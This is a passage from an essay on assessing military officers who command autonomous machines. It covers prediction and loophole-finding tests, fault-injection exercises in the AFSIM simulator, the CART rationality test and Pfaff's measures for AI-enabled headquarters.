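If every wrong report came from a foggy day, an officer could pass by distrusting all reports made in fog. The test should therefore include correct reports made in fog, decoys in clear weather and real vehicles to which the detector gave low scores. A final set of reports could come from a different detector, whose weakness the officer can find only by reading its test record.

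### Predicting the machine and finding unsafe cases

An officer who knows a machine should be able to predict what it will do. Examiners could describe 20 situations, ask for predictions, and then check them by running each situation in a simulator with the machine's own software. Because machines usually do what anyone would expect, examiners could also give the questions to people who have never read the machine's file and drop any that most of them get right. A question about the survey vessel losing contact near the boundary would probably stay in the test, since few of these people would guess that it heads straight home across foreign waters.

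Finding unsafe cases is a more open-ended task. A computer could run all 1,024 combinations of conditions for the survey vessel in advance, and the examiners would mark those that end in a collision, a boundary crossing or people left without help. The officer would then get the vessel's file and two hours to find the unsafe cases.

Examiners should count the causes an officer identifies rather than the unsafe combinations. If 90 combinations are unsafe and 60 of them involve the straight route home, an officer who notices that route has found one cause. Officers could also pass by listing nearly everything, or by writing "fog" and leaving the examiner to fill in the explanation. To prevent this, examiners could allow only ten entries and ask officers to explain each one and propose a change to the plan. They can then rerun the simulation with each change to see whether the harm disappears.

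The best officers may find a real danger that the simulator leaves out. An engineer should judge such answers by hand, or those officers will lose marks for correct answers.

### Writing an order that others try to misread

The officer receives a mission and a description of the machine and writes the order. A separate team then looks for ways the machine could follow every line and still defeat the purpose or harm someone. For example, the checkable version of the survey order requires the vessel to stop its engine in fog but includes no condition for restarting it, so the vessel could drift long after the fog has lifted.

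The score would be the number of loopholes, weighted by the harm each could do. Since a determined reader can misread almost anything, a third person should decide whether each reading is fair.

An officer without the skill could most easily pass by writing an order so restrictive that the vessel never leaves harbour. Examiners therefore also need to simulate the order and score how much of the survey the vessel completes. A memorised template would also help a weak officer, unless the mission differs from those on the course.

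The result depends on how good the other team is at finding loopholes. Examiners can measure this by secretly planting ten loopholes in one of the orders the team checks. If the team finds seven, it probably misses about three in ten, so another order in which it finds seven is likely to have about ten.

### Tracing a cause that the examiners planted

In a simulator, examiners can plant a fault, save the logs and rerun the voyage with any one event changed, so they know which events affected the outcome. After a real accident, investigators may never learn whether their explanation was right.

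The officer would receive the logs and a list of ten events, and for each event would estimate the chance that the accident would have happened without it. Examiners can score these estimates like any other probability judgements. This test is harder to fake than one that asks for a single cause, because an officer who has taken the course may guess which faults its instructors like to plant.

Many people will blame whatever looks strangest in the logs. Some cases should therefore include a conspicuous fault that had no effect, and others should include two faults, either of which would have caused the accident on its own. In at least one case, the examiners should remove enough records that the right answer is "cannot tell".

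The method works best for faults in machines. If the simulation includes a human operator, the program's author has to decide how that operator would react to an earlier alert, so the "true" answer is partly the author's opinion.

### Exercises with planted faults

An exercise can test several of these abilities at once and under time pressure. Examiners could make the information in it unreliable by a known amount, using a method that Tryhorn and four colleagues at the US Air Force Institute of Technology developed in *Exploring Fog of War Concepts in Wargame Scenarios* (Tryhorn, 2021). *Modeling fog of war effects in AFSIM* (Tryhorn, Dill and colleagues, 2023) is a later journal paper on the method. AFSIM is a US Air Force framework for simulating battles.

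The method treats a force as a commander, sensors and weapons, joined by communication links. An analyst can switch a sensor off, add errors to the direction or distance it measures, or make it slower to recognise a target. The analyst can also cut a link, delay its messages, or limit how many can queue. The software lists every sensor and link in a scenario, so the analyst can change the settings in one window.

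Tryhorn and his colleagues tried the tool on a simulated air defence group protecting ten tanks from five bombers. They ran the scenario 100 times at each setting and counted a run as a failure if the bombers destroyed more than half the tanks. The defence began to fail when the tracking radar's directional error reached 2.5% to 3%. With all links working, the defence lost an average of 0.25 tanks. Cutting off one of its three missile launchers raised the loss to 0.75 tanks, and cutting off two raised it to more than half the tanks.

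Examiners need to record whether and how quickly the officer noticed the fault, and how many working sensors or links the officer wrongly distrusted. They should not grade the officer by the outcome. With the launchers, an officer who never noticed the first dead link would lose hardly any more tanks than one who noticed it at once. As in training, some exercises should have no fault.

Tryhorn and his colleagues showed only that the tool could change results in the expected direction. In the air defence scenario, several settings had no useful effect, including the number of attempts to resend a message. The error in distance had to reach about 125 kilometres before the defence failed, although the missiles' blast radius was 100 metres. They suggest that a fault in AFSIM may be the cause. A follow-up, *Applying Fog Analysis Tool to AFSIM Multi-Domain CLASS Scenarios*, used cyber, land, air,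 sea and space scenarios. More interference generally led to more failures, but the amount needed differed so much between scenarios that analysts would have to set it separately for each one.

Software made the commander's decisions in these trials, so the results do not show how well the tool would test people. The faults may also differ from those of real equipment. Devitt notes that the tool needs more development before formal verification and validation can begin. One improvement Tryhorn proposes, letting an analyst change the faults while a scenario is running, would be especially useful to examiners.

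### Why one exercise proves little

Friedman gives the example of a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The estimate may have been wrong, or the general may have been unlucky. Similarly, the result of a single exercise can't show whether a commander was skilled or lucky. In one of Tryhorn's sea scenarios, with messages delayed by 20 seconds, the attackers destroyed a ship in 74% of runs. The same software made the decisions each time, so the results differed because of luck.

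Suppose that good commanders succeed in 80% of exercises and weak ones in 60%, and that an officer is equally likely to be either. One success raises the chance that the officer is good from 50% to only 57%, and one failure lowers it to 33%. Over ten exercises, a good commander would be expected to succeed in eight and a weak one in six, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors. Ten exercises therefore distinguish good commanders from weak ones hardly better than 20 probability judgements do, and they cost far more.

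Examiners can learn more from an exercise by scoring each decision than by scoring only the outcome. An officer who judges 30 reports in an afternoon provides 30 pieces of evidence, though they are not fully independent. The outcome can still be useful in the after-action review, as long as nobody treats it as a grade.

### General tests of rational thinking

Armed forces could also use an existing test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which has 20 subtests. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published it in a 2016 book, *The Rationality Quotient*, and Devitt cites their work for assessing probabilistic reasoning. Stanovich and West consider rationality distinct from intelligence and think it needs a different kind of test, according to *Finding a way to measure — and perhaps develop — “good thinking”* by the John Templeton Foundation,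 which funded their work.

Most people can finish a short form of the test, with 11 subtests, in under two hours, according to *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of the book. Some subtests cover probability and scientific reasoning, and one measures whether people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. Four cover beliefs that interfere with clear thinking, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories.

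Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART*, checked whether the questions in each subtest measure a single ability. If they don't, two people can get the same score for different reasons. They gave 185 first-year engineering students a Dutch translation with 12 subtests, including an added scale of open-minded thinking. All the questions formed a single scale in only two subtests, some did in three, and none did in seven.

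The subtest on probabilistic and statistical reasoning, which matters most for commanders, scored 0.12 on a measure of how well its questions fit together. Researchers usually want at least 0.3. A shorter subtest on handling numerical probabilities scored 0.51. However, some students found the test tedious, and many skipped questions, leaving an average of 20% of the answers to each question missing. The researchers counted many of these gaps as wrong answers. The low result is a reason to treat the test's scores with caution, but it does not show that the test would fail with motivated officers.

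Most research on how rational thinking relates to job performance covers only one part of it, cognitive reflection. This is the ability to stop and correct an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. For example, if a radio and its battery cost $110 together and the radio costs $100 more than the battery, many people say the battery costs $10, but it costs $5.

*Criterion Validity of Cognitive Reflection for Predicting Job Performance and Training Proficiency* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2021) combined earlier studies and called cognitive reflection an excellent predictor of job performance and training proficiency. But cognitive reflection overlaps with general mental ability, which many employers already test. *Cognitive reflection and general mental ability as predictors of job performance* (Salgado, Otero and Moscoso, 2019) found in four samples that cognitive reflection predicted only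 a little beyond general mental ability. It measured job performance by ratings from assessment centres, where candidates do simulated work. *Cognitive Reflection, Life Satisfaction, Emotional Balance and Job Performance*, partly funded by a grant to Salgado, concluded that cognitive reflection may not matter much at work.

This evidence does not show that the full CART predicts how well officers command machines. Someone who has seen the puzzles before can score well, and someone who solves them for the first time may still know nothing about how a survey vessel fails. The test could help a college find officers who need extra teaching in probability, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who may sign a directive.

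### Testing the whole headquarters

In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues for assessing the whole arrangement of people, tools and data. In an AI-enabled headquarters, software sorts the data, flags anything unusual and suggests explanations, while people judge what the output means and decide what to do. Pfaff concludes that no single person holds the resulting knowledge.

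Pfaff also thinks that a record of past accuracy is often the wrong basis for trust. It works for software that identifies a tank, because someone can check the picture. Results are a less reliable way to judge a plan or a forecast of the enemy's intentions, because a plan that failed may have been the best available, and one that succeeded may have relied on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff therefore asks how well the whole arrangement fits its environment, as well as whether the output was right.

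Pfaff's example is a group of armoured vehicles that are too spread out for a defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. The software flags the pattern, and soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable. They then look for evidence of each, such as radio signals or supply vehicles. Pfaff proposes 13 measures in three groups, and the table shows how they apply to this example.

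| Group | Measures | Applied to the armoured vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Accuracy at the right level of detail; economy and survivability; flexibility; detection of anomalies; display of uncertainty; intelligibility | Does the display make the odd spacing clear, and show how uncertain the software's assessment is? |
| Inferential fit | Plausibility; coherence; fit with the context; value for action | Do the staff and software produce several explanations and compare each with the evidence? |
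| Output and adaptive fit | Quality of decisions; response to feedback; capacity to reassess | Does the headquarters drop the idea of a feint when new reports contradict it? |

The measure for anomalies is the most precise, and it uses a standard figure called the F1 score. If there are ten real anomalies and the system flags 12 events, eight of them real, its precision is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%, and its recall is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. The F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.73.

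To assess plausibility, staff would list rival explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening, and score how well each accounts for the evidence. To assess decision quality, Pfaff draws on eight criteria from earlier research, such as timeliness and whether the result matched the intention. The headquarters would rescore every measure in each decision cycle and track the trend.

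Most of the measures have no scale or pass mark yet, and several depend on the opinions of the staff being assessed. A staff persuaded by fluent but wrong explanations will rate the system as highly intelligible and its hypotheses as plausible. Outside judges would help, and so would exercises with planted faults, because the examiners would know what the faults were. Pfaff accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision until after its execution, but argues that a headquarters needs only a good enough fit, meaning a better one than its opponent's.

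### Individual tests or system tests

Devitt's reason for testing individuals is that she insists on tying actions in war to specific people, although she considers whether the team that plans a machine's future actions should share responsibility for them. If one officer signs the directive, that officer's own abilities matter.

However, testing officers individually would miss faults in the training, equipment and organisation around them. The Patriot crews might have passed an exam on probability and still not have known about the test findings that never reached their trainers. An excellent officer can also fail because the display hides a crucial figure or the engineer who understands the software works in another building.

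A system test could find those faults but miss a weak commander. If an experienced deputy catches the commander's mistakes, the headquarters will score well until the deputy leaves. Scores could also rise while people's skills decline. Pfaff illustrates this danger with ancient hunters who killed only male gazelles, starting with the largest. The smaller males left to breed had smaller offspring, until the herd was no longer a useful source of food. A headquarters that relies on good software may similarly lose the ability to manage without it, and this may not show in its scores until the software fails.

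Examiners can separate the commander's effect on the results from the staff's by having six commanders each run an exercise with six different staffs, though 36 exercises are expensive. A commander who does well with most of the staffs probably deserves the credit, while a staff that does badly under every commander probably has a problem with its people, tools or procedures. Six results for each commander and staff would reveal only large differences. A cheaper check is to switch off the software or remove the deputy halfway through an exercise.

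Armed forces can test both officers and headquarters, just as aviation both licenses pilots and certifies aircraft. They could require an officer to pass individual tests before signing any directive, and the headquarters to pass a system test before a deployment and after any major change of staff or software. Pfaff's argument implies an individual standard in any case, because he says armed forces must decide what counts as good enough AI literacy before they use these systems.

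### Whether any force certifies its commanders

None of the research or proposals described here identifies an armed force that certifies commanders on Devitt's five abilities, though some forces may do so without publishing it. Devitt mentions benchmarks only as a possibility. Friedman writes that most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data they need to find and correct errors of judgement.

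The existing practices closest to a test of these skills cover either particular equipment, like the examinations for Israeli Patriot crews, or stages of a deployment. In 2019, Australia listed training and certification among its controls on autonomous weapons, both when it accepts a system and before deployment. Devitt's summary of these controls includes training in proficiency and law, but no standard for reasoning about probability or interpreting a machine's confidence reports.
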